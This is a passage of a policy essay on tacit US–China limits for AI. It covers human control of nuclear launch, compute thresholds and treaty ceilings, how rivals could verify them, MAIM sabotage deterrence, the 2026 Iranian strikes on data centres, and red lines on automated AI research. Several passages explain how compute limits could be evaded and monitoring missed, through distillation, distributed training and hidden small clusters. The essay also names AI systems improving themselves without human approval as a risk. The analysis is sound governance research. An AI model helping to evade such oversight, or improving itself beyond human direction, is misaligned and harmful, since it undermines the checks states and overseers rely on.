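Biden and Xi probably gave up nothing in Lima in 2024. Leaders have good reason to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves, and even the Soviet Union seems to have kept people in its Dead Hand system. Neither government's account of the Lima meeting makes its own restraint conditional on the other's, as a tacit bargain would require. Washington had adopted its rule two years earlier, without waiting for Beijing.

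States may become more tempted to automate the decision, however. A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has a reason to let its weapons fire without them. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation could make nuclear threats more credible by reducing human control over them. Schelling's house buyer likewise makes his offer more credible by binding himself with a bet. The 2024 report on nuclear command also warns that fear of falling behind could push the five recognised nuclear powers into adopting AI before anyone has shown that it is reliable.

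If so, a good time to draw the line is when nobody wants to cross it. Public statements and work at the United Nations helped build the tradition against using atomic weapons. The Lima sentence has begun to work in a similar way, since the General Assembly quoted it a year later and urged other states to say the same. Officials inside each government can also cite it. An officer who wanted to automate the launch order would have to ask for an exception to his president's promise, much as MacArthur needed Washington's permission to bomb Manchuria.

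The norm would be more useful if it covered the stages where governments want to use AI. They could say publicly that warning software must never be the only source for an alarm, or that a leader's advisers must include people who have seen the raw data. *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), a study by the Institute for Security and Technology for the US State Department, proposed measures to build confidence between rivals for this reason. A rival could not verify such rules from outside either, but a government might keep them anyway, because a false alarm endangers the country that believes it as much as the country wrongly suspected of attacking.

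## Compute thresholds as limits on training AI

A promise about nuclear weapons limits how governments use AI. Other proposals would limit how capable AI becomes, usually by capping training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide cap. It prefers this measure to tests of what a model can do because governments can quantify compute and step in before a dangerous model exists.

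### How to estimate training compute

A language model learns from tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, the numbers that determine the model's output. The European Commission (2025) gives the resulting formula in its guidelines for developers:

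training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above a threshold of 10^25 and below one of 10^26.

Developers can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, 10,000 H100s would take 84 days to train the example model.

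The Commission accepts compute estimates with an error margin of 30%. Deciding what to count is harder. The Commission counts fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, and the compute used to generate private training data, including data the developer discards. It excludes safety tests and failed experiments. Another government could reasonably draw up a different list.

### Thresholds in law

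The legal thresholds in the table require developers who cross them to tell the authorities or the public more about what they are doing, and sometimes to take safety measures, but none of them bans a training run.

| Where | FLOP | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 10^23 | Helps decide whether a model is "general-purpose", which brings duties such as a copyright policy | In force |
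| European Union | 10^25 | A presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to notify the Commission and report serious incidents | In force |
| United States (2023 executive order) | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government | Revoked |
| California | 10^26 | Safety and transparency disclosures | In force |
| New York | 10^26 | Published safety protocols from large developers | Starts 1 January 2027 |
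| Illinois | 10^26 | Similar disclosures, plus yearly independent audits of large developers | Enacted in 2026 |
| China | None found | | |

The European rules have the strongest penalties. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict market access and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the three American states put heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, lists European, American and British threshold schemes but no Chinese one.

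The American federal government has moved away from compute thresholds. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that a classified testing process determines which models the scheme covers. Secrecy may suit a domestic programme, but Beijing can't treat a threshold as a focal point without knowing where it is.

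As companies spend more on training, fixed thresholds cover more models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, says the 10^25 threshold covered only a handful of models when the European law passed and could cover hundreds within a few years. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Regulators who want to supervise only the leading models will therefore want to raise the threshold.

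### Ceilings in draft treaties

A ceiling would prohibit training above a certain amount of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international agreements on AI, four of which give figures. Two of the four are *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

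| Proposal | Prohibited above | Licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 | No figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 |

The first two proposals would ban the example model, and the other two would require a licence for it.

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI says in its *Summary* (2026) that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, which explains the low ceiling. Their draft would also monitor clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, so a smaller cluster could hardly break it alone.

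### Whether a number can be a focal point

A compute ceiling is a limit of degree, the sort Schelling distrusted. The four treaty drafts closely resemble the test he proposed for atomic weapons, in which people would try to write down matching limits without consulting each other. All four set the ceiling at a power of ten, but only two set the same one, and the highest is a thousand times the lowest. The drafts differed even though their writers could read each other's work. Schelling's players had the same trouble matching amounts of money.

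The legal thresholds don't help much in choosing a limit, because laws use both 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Nothing in particular happens to a model at either figure. A government that had trained a model with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP could argue, probably correctly, that the model was no more dangerous than one trained with 10^25.

On the other hand, a number can outlast the rule that made it prominent. After Trump revoked the 2023 order, three states still used its figure of 10^26. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how New York changed its law to match California's more closely, replacing a compute test for "large" developers with a revenue test. The states copied each other openly and had a practical reason to, since most of the same companies operate in all three. But American laws are public, so China can see the figure too.

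Powers of ten are also far enough apart that measurement errors matter only near the threshold. An honest developer might report 10^25 for a run that used 1.2 × 10^25, but no developer would exceed a threshold tenfold by accident. One limit of degree did last in Korea, the rule that kept American aircraft 12 miles from Soviet territory.

A round number with a precedent could probably work as a limit, but the existing precedents are thresholds for reporting. Companies are expected to cross them, and each model that does makes the threshold look less like a place to stop. To turn 10^26 operations into a ceiling, one government would probably have to propose it openly.

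### Why the number has to keep moving

Unlike the Yalu River, which stayed in place throughout the war, a compute ceiling would have to be lowered regularly, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less training. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year.

At the slowest of these rates, training a model as capable as the example would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 4 × 10^24 after two. A developer could legally train it under a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP after about 14 months. At the fastest rate, training it would take only 10^22 FLOP after two years, the level at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring.

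Governments could lower the ceiling to keep up, but 4 × 10^24 stands out no more than 3 × 10^24 or 5 × 10^24. If they moved only between powers of ten, they would have to cut the ceiling tenfold about every 25 months at the slowest rate, and every seven months at the fastest. Each cut would reopen the question of where to stop and give a government another chance to suspect that its rival wanted a pause for its own reasons.

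Revising a threshold is difficult even for a single authority, and two rivals without a treaty have no authority that can do it for both. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission has to amend the European threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. Yet in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, despite requests from experts and EU governments. The threshold was still 10^25 in late July.

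A ceiling on training compute might slow the algorithmic progress that would make it less effective. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need compute to develop and test better algorithms. But a ceiling on each training run would still allow any number of smaller experiments, so it would probably slow this work much less than a limit on the total number of chips would.

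Developers can also improve a model after training by giving it more compute for each answer, so that it can work through a problem at greater length or produce many answers and choose the best. Ansari suggests that an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that uses much more compute per answer. These figures are illustrative, but the gap between them is as wide as the one between the American threshold and the strictest treaty ceiling. None of the thresholds Ansari reviewed covers compute used to run a model.

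*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests combining the two amounts into a weighted sum of their logarithms. This might track a model's abilities better, but rivals would then have to agree on the weights as well as the ceiling, and no pair of weights stands out.

Monitoring how people run models is also harder between rivals than within one country. Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control how models are used. Companies already have the basic technology for fifteen, but none was adequate against a technically capable state that was running the model and wanted to cheat.

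Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's output, creates another gap. Suppose the example model writes 5 trillion tokens, which takes about 4 × 10^24 FLOP because the computer only has to make predictions. A model with 40 billion parameters then trains on them, using another 1.2 × 10^24. The total is 5.2 × 10^24, about half the European threshold. The Commission does not count the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the large model. The small model would probably be less capable than the large one, but more capable than expected from its own training compute.

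Fine-tuning takes even less compute, typically under 1% of what the original training used, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A state could keep improving a model it had trained before the ceiling existed, although Scher and colleagues try to prevent this with a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for work after the original training.

### What a rival could check

A rival would first want to know how many chips the other side has. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. It located the data centres for only 15% of the total, but it searched only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest but would still leave around a million chips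 unaccounted for.

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chip circuits. Export controls use these bottlenecks to reduce the number of chips a rival can buy, and Washington learns something about who wants them from the licence applications. China gets little such information in return, since it has no similar hold over American chip supplies.

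A count of a country's chips measures only how much training it could do. If the 1.12 million chips attributed to China were all as fast as an H100 and worked together at half speed, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in about two days. In practice they are spread across many sites and do other work, but a country with that many chips could still exceed any of these ceilings without acquiring more.

Satellites can help find the buildings, mainly by their cooling equipment. The table combines what Koopmanschap and Barten say about sites of different sizes with the time each site would need to exceed a ceiling, again at half speed.

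| H100s at the site | What is visible from outside | Days to 10^24 | Days to 10^25 | Days to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | A cooling plant unusually large for the building | 2 | 23 | 234 |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | 23 | 234 | 2,340 |
| 100 | Almost nothing, as the site fits in a 12-metre container | 234 | 2,340 | 23,400 |

In one test, a program searching satellite images for data centres found every site using more than 10 megawatts, about the power of 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller sites. Satellites could therefore probably find a site able to perform 10^26 operations within a year, unless its owner tried hard to hide it. A lower ceiling might prevent more danger, but it would be harder to check. Satellites would be much less useful for checking a ceiling of 10^24 operations, which a cluster that looks like a hotel could break in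 just over three weeks.

Distributed training makes violations of a compute threshold harder to detect. Ten sites with 1,000 H100s each have the same total computing power as one site with 10,000. Training across ten sites is slower because they have to exchange data over long distances, but better methods are reducing the slowdown. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that if a state actively conceals its facilities, nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

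Proposals for telling whether the chips at a site are training a model or serving customers rely on inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning part of the declared work to see whether the results match. All of these require the owner's cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten think such a system could work for declared sites, but they don't consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

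### Banning new training altogether

A rule of "no new training runs" resembles "no gas" more than a compute threshold does. Zero is clearly distinct from any other limit, and it would not need to change as algorithms improved. A government that found clear evidence of a secret run could call it a breach without first estimating its size.

But the ban would still need a definition of training. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters much as the original training does, and companies use it to fix faults as well as add abilities. Students train small models on ordinary computers. Exempting small runs would again require choosing a number, and banning them would mean policing anyone with a suitable computer. Even Scher and colleagues, who want a very strict agreement, chose a ceiling above zero.

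The table compares a ceiling with a complete ban, using the same six questions as for nuclear command.

| Question | A ceiling on training compute | No new training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a limit of kind? | No | Yes, if both sides agree what training is |
| Is it the only obvious stopping place? | No, several powers of ten compete | Nearly |
| Would the other side see a breach? | Probably not without inspections | Probably not, unless the developer released the model |
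| Can the disadvantaged side live with it? | Perhaps, if the ceiling is high | Doubtful |
| Do governments control those who could cross it? | Partly, through a few large companies | Less, because many more people could cross it |
| Could the two sides restore it after a breach? | Perhaps, but the new model would remain | Perhaps, but the new model would remain |

A ban would be clearer, but it would hardly be easier to verify, because data centres would still be busy running existing models.

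It would also keep the leader ahead, which would give the follower good reason to reject it. The leader's companies would object too, because they have spent heavily expecting to sell better models.

A ceiling on training compute lets the follower catch up only if it is well above the compute used to train existing models. The follower could then keep training larger models until it reached the ceiling, where the leader would have had to stop. A ceiling of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP would be too low, because developers have already trained models above both figures. Unless the leader agreed to give up its existing models, the follower would be promising never to build what its rival already had.

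## Other all-or-nothing limits: data centres, civilian infrastructure and automated AI research

Rivals could adopt some limits without having to choose a number. They could leave each other's AI data centres alone, keep AI-enabled cyberattacks away from civilian infrastructure, or make sure that people direct all AI research.

### Data centres as sanctuaries

The nearest equivalent in AI to sparing the Manchurian airfields would be for the United States and China each not to attack the data centres where the other trains its most capable models. Both sides would know if a missile had hit one.

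The best-known proposal for deterrence in AI depends on threatening such attacks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power would let a rival build AI that could dominate it. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Schmidt used to run Google. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that bids for dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks, and finally by bombing data centres.

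MAIM is meant mainly to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without people. A data centre is therefore a sanctuary only while it isn't used for this. American restraint in Manchuria also had a condition, that there be no major air attack, but American commanders could see such an attack, whereas a satellite can't show whether people or AI systems are directing the research inside a building.

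Critics doubt that the threat would stop anyone. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives it up or a rival wrecks it, so it has little reason to give it up. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that superintelligence would be worth 100 to a state, that sabotage works 80% of the time, and that the victim loses 10 on top of its programme. Stopping is worth 0, but carrying on is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 = 12. The state would prefer to stop only if the extra loss exceeded 25, and an attack that did that much damage would be much closer to ordinary war.

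Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat can be useful without stopping the state altogether, because it may push the state towards safer methods. Suppose the state could instead keep people in charge of the research. This would be slower and worth only 40, but it would not provoke an attack, so the state would prefer it to an average of 12. The reply is good as long as the rival can tell the two sorts of research apart.

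In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that sabotage could deter as reliably as nuclear retaliation, partly because the victim may not know who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM works by stopping dangerous projects in advance, so it doesn't matter whether the victim can name the attacker. But they also say that a rival could learn from early acts of sabotage that it has crossed a line. Anonymous sabotage is a poor way to send that message, because if a data centre's cooling system fails, its owners may just blame the manufacturer.

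There may also be little time to act. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that such plans assume rivals can spot a particular level of progress and interrupt it before anyone builds smarter-than-human AI. David Abecassis of MIRI thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. If Abecassis is right, a frightened government would have to attack well before the recursion started, when the rival's research looked much like everyone else's.

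General Clark felt the same pressure to strike first in 1953. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could lead to premature attacks, but they blame the race to superintelligence, not their proposal. They are partly right, since governments would think about sabotage even if no one had named it. But the more a government treats sabotage as normal policy, the less reason its rival has to think its own data centres are safe.

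Some strategists at RAND would rather make an attack less worthwhile. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to make American AI resilient enough to survive an attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. MAIM instead relies on data centres staying vulnerable and discourages states from protecting them so heavily that a rival would be alarmed. Resilience seems safer, because a frightened government would gain less from attacking early.

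### The strikes on data centres in 2026

Before 2026 the limit had some basis in practice, because spies and hackers attacked data centres but armies did not bomb commercial ones. The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iranian drones struck commercial data centres the next day. According to *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, this was the first documented case of a military deliberately attacking such centres.

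| Date in 2026 | Data centre | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates | Iranian drones hit both |
| 1 March | An Amazon site in Bahrain | A strike nearby damaged it, perhaps by accident |
| 11 March | Bank Sepah, Tehran | A missile hit it, apparently an American or Israeli one |
| 1 April | Amazon in Bahrain | An Iranian drone reportedly hit it |
| 2 April | Oracle in Dubai | Iran claimed a strike, which Dubai denied |
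| 5–6 April | Sharif University, Tehran | Iranian state media reported an American-Israeli strike |
| 21 July | Amazon in Bahrain | Iran said its cruise missiles had destroyed it |

Most of this sequence comes from NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*, and the Dubai denial comes from China Daily (2026). The strike on Sharif University is the closest to an attack on a rival's AI programme. The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) reports that the site supported Iran's national AI platform. Israel said it was attacking military facilities inside universities, so it may not have been trying to slow Iranian AI.

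Iran said it had hit the Amazon sites to find out how they supported enemy forces. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence institute RUSI, calls it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the sites. Cloud companies don't publish customer lists or say where they keep each customer's work, and they can move that work between sites.

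The law doesn't draw a simple line either. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that a data centre becomes a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A site running AI for an army's operations would qualify, but one that had only trained the model before the war would not. Lawyers also disagree about whether an attacker has to count the damage to civilian servers in the same building. Soldiers with good intelligence can apply these rules case by case, but two enemies could easily reach different answers about the same building. A limit that protected every data centre would be much easier to recognise, though an army would have to spare computers that might be helping to aim missiles at it.

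Both sides widened their targets during the war. RTHK (2026) reported that after the strike on Bank Sepah, Iran's military said the enemy had given it "free rein" to attack American and Israeli economic centres and banks. An Iranian news agency listed the regional offices of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as possible targets in what it called "infrastructure warfare" (Oman Observer's *Iran signals it will hit US, Israeli economic and tech targets* quotes the list). Iran had already hit Amazon ten days before the bank strike, so that strike can't have been its original reason for attacking the company, even though these threats make it look as if a limit collapsed one reprisal at a time.

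Iran also called the July attack a reprisal, this time for alleged American strikes on a nuclear plant under construction. Morales (2026), in *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*, notes that the attack came weeks after a ceasefire and that Amazon had moved its operations out of the building in early April.

The United Arab Emirates had planned to build a five-gigawatt AI campus on a single site in Abu Dhabi. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that it will probably spread the project across the country, and may put some of it underground or inside mountains. Hendrycks and Khoja had argued that frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily. The Emirati plans don't disprove this, but they make it harder to tell why a government is hardening its data centres. It may be preparing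 a bid for dominance, or it may only want to protect them from attacks like those in Bahrain.

The war is weak evidence about the United States and China. Iran was already under heavy attack and had less to lose by widening the war, and it struck buildings in neighbouring countries, not on American soil. According to NDTV, Iran also fired thousands of missiles and drones at the Gulf states, so the data centres may have been targets of convenience. A Chinese missile aimed at a data centre in Virginia would be an attack on the United States whatever the building contained. As with the Yalu, the border would probably protect the site more than its being a data centre would. American data centres in third countries lack that protection, and UNIDIR warns that attacks on them could draw neutral states into a war.

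### Cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure

A ban limited to AI-enabled cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or water systems would be hard to verify. Engineers investigating a disabled power station may eventually find the malicious code, but they usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it. A ban on all cyberattacks against these targets would be clearer. AI matters mainly because it could make such attacks cheaper and more common.

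States already seem to observe some limits on hacking. They constantly break into each other's networks, but no intrusion has yet started a war between major powers. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, two American strategists, call this "agreed competition", adapting a phrase from the nuclear theorist Herman Kahn. In their account, states tacitly accept continual hacking as long as its effects stay below those of an armed attack, and they have learned roughly where that boundary lies through action rather than negotiation.

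The record fits this fairly well. In December 2015, hackers whom Western governments link to Russia cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for a few hours. NotPetya, a destructive program released in Ukraine in 2017, spread to companies around the world and caused damage that the White House put at about $10 billion. The United States blamed the Russian military and responded with sanctions and criminal charges, not force. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese government hackers had broken into the networks of power, water and transport companies, apparently to be able to disrupt those networks in a future crisis. China denied it.

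But the same record would also fit there being no agreement, with each government doing whatever it thinks it can get away with. The boundary is also a matter of degree, because nobody has said how long a blackout has to last before it resembles an armed attack. In 2021 President Biden tried to draw a clearer line by giving President Putin a list of sixteen sectors that hackers should leave alone. These were the sectors that American policy calls critical infrastructure, which range from dams to hotels, so the list covered most of the economy.

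Hendrycks and Khoja think a vague line can still work. They point out that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and that nobody has taken down the American grid. The threat may have deterred an attack, or no capable government may have had a good enough reason to launch one yet.

Secrecy makes these explanations very hard to tell apart. A government that finds no intruder in a computer network doesn't know whether its rival is holding back or hiding well. An intruder it does find may be spying or preparing an attack, since both need the same access. American eavesdroppers soon identified the Soviet pilots in Korea, but a hacker who leaves false clues may deceive the rival as well as the public.

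An example with invented numbers shows how this could undermine a limit that depends on retaliation. Suppose a rival government carries out 10 of every 100 attacks on a country's infrastructure, and criminals and others carry out the remaining 90. Investigators blame the rival for nine of its own attacks, but also for one in ten of the others, which is another nine, so half of their accusations are false. If AI tools tripled the number of attacks by everyone else, investigators would wrongly blame the rival for 27, and only one accusation in four would be right. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also expect capable AI hackers to lower the barriers for rogue actors.

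The Iran war shows that a cyberattack on a bank needn't stay separate from the rest of a war. The Jerusalem Post reported that an apparent cyberattack disrupted Bank Sepah and another state bank on 10 March, the day before the missile hit Sepah's data centre. Sepah served ordinary customers but also paid much of Iran's military, so the attackers could have called it a military target. Attackers could make the same argument about many power grids, because army bases use them too.

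### AI research without people directing it

"People direct AI research" sounds like the promise that a human will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but a nuclear launch is a single order, while research involves thousands of small choices about what to try, how to test it and which results to believe.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers about automating AI research in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, but almost all favoured more transparency, such as requiring companies to report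 how much of their research they have automated.

Even supporters of red lines saw a problem in writing one. A forecaster in the study said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. A test score is easy to check, but it may not reflect how dangerous a model is. "No autonomous self-improvement" is closer to what people fear, but nobody knows how to measure it. One participant noted that even a compiler, the software that turns a programmer's code into machine instructions, does some optimising of its own.

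Schelling's negotiators only needed a point that stood out, but a red line on AI research also has to be in about the right place. One researcher at an AI company thought any fixed line chosen now might look silly later, because AI could cross it without much happening.

The participants mostly expected automation to come gradually. AI would first speed up people's work, then take over parts of a project while people directed the project as a whole, and finally run the whole research cycle. By late 2026 AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading companies and doing a growing share of the research, but had not replaced the people in charge. That puts the companies somewhere in the second stage, and it is hard to say what event would mark the start of the third.

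A company could also drift into automated AI research without breaking its promise. A researcher who spends five minutes on each proposal can read 96 in an eight-hour day. If the AI suggests 100 experiments a day, she reads nearly all of them. If it suggests 10,000, she reads about 1%, and the company can still say that a person directs the work.

The study was small, and its sample wasn't random. The researchers invited 182 people, and found ten of the 25 participants through their own contacts and recommendations. The study also contains very little about China, which matters because both countries would have to find the limit obvious. A Chinese professor in the study said that people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, didn't think an intelligence explosion was possible, and that Chinese companies cared more about products. But at least some people on both sides had already noticed the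 same line. In the Beijing consensus of 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed that "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval".

A rival would have trouble seeing a breach of a limit on automated AI research. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep to themselves any AI that can do such research, and only a fifth expected a public release. Companies would have good reason to keep it, since such a system is most valuable to a company that doesn't share it.

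None of the three candidates does well on all six questions.

| Question | Data centres left alone | No AI-enabled attacks on civilian infrastructure | People direct all AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a limit of kind? | Yes, for bombs and missiles | Partly, as spying and preparing an attack look alike | Only if both sides agree what directing means |
| Is it the only obvious stopping place? | Nearly, though a national border is more obvious | No | No |
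| Would the other side see a breach? | Yes for bombing, perhaps not for sabotage | It would see the damage, but might not know who did it | Probably not |
| Can the disadvantaged side live with it? | Doubtful if it thinks its rival is about to win | Probably, in peacetime | Doubtful if automation is its best chance of catching up |
| Do governments control those who could cross it? | Mostly | Only partly, because of criminals | Partly, through a few companies |
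| Could the two sides restore it after a breach? | Perhaps, but Iran struck again after a ceasefire | Probably, as relations survived earlier attacks | Perhaps, but the new model would remain |

### Public appeals for red lines and a slower pace

In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including several Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026, but governments have not done so. The appeal left the choice of limits to governments, though its organisers gave examples.

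| Example | Is it a limit of kind? |
|---|---|
| AI must not have authority to launch nuclear weapons | Yes |
| AI must not pass itself off as a human | Yes, though it matters little to military rivals |
| Weapons must not kill without meaningful human control | It depends on what counts as "meaningful" |
| Nobody may release, without control, AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | Partly, as a release is a clear act but the ability to disrupt is a matter of degree |
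| AI must not copy or significantly improve itself without human permission | Copying is fairly clear, but "significantly" is a matter of degree |
| People must be able to shut an AI down at once if they lose control of it | Yes in principle, but nobody can be sure until they try |

The examples closest to limits of kind concern a single act, such as launching a missile or claiming to be human. Examples that concern an AI system's capabilities have the problem that the interviewed researchers described.

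In September 2026, Amodei called instead for "pacing the frontier", which meant going slowly enough for safety research and institutions to catch up. More than 1,300 computer scientists then signed an open letter on pacing, according to Fudenberg and Koh. The letter urged the American government to support an international effort to build the tools that pacing would need.

A limit on pace is a limit of degree, and in some ways a worse one than a compute ceiling, because there is no standard unit for the speed of AI progress or of safety research. But the leading companies would have less reason to fight it than a complete halt, because they could keep improving their models and earning money from them. The letter's request for tools is sensible because rivals who can't measure each other's speed can't recognise a slower pace. They would probably have to negotiate the measurements before either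 could count on the other's restraint.
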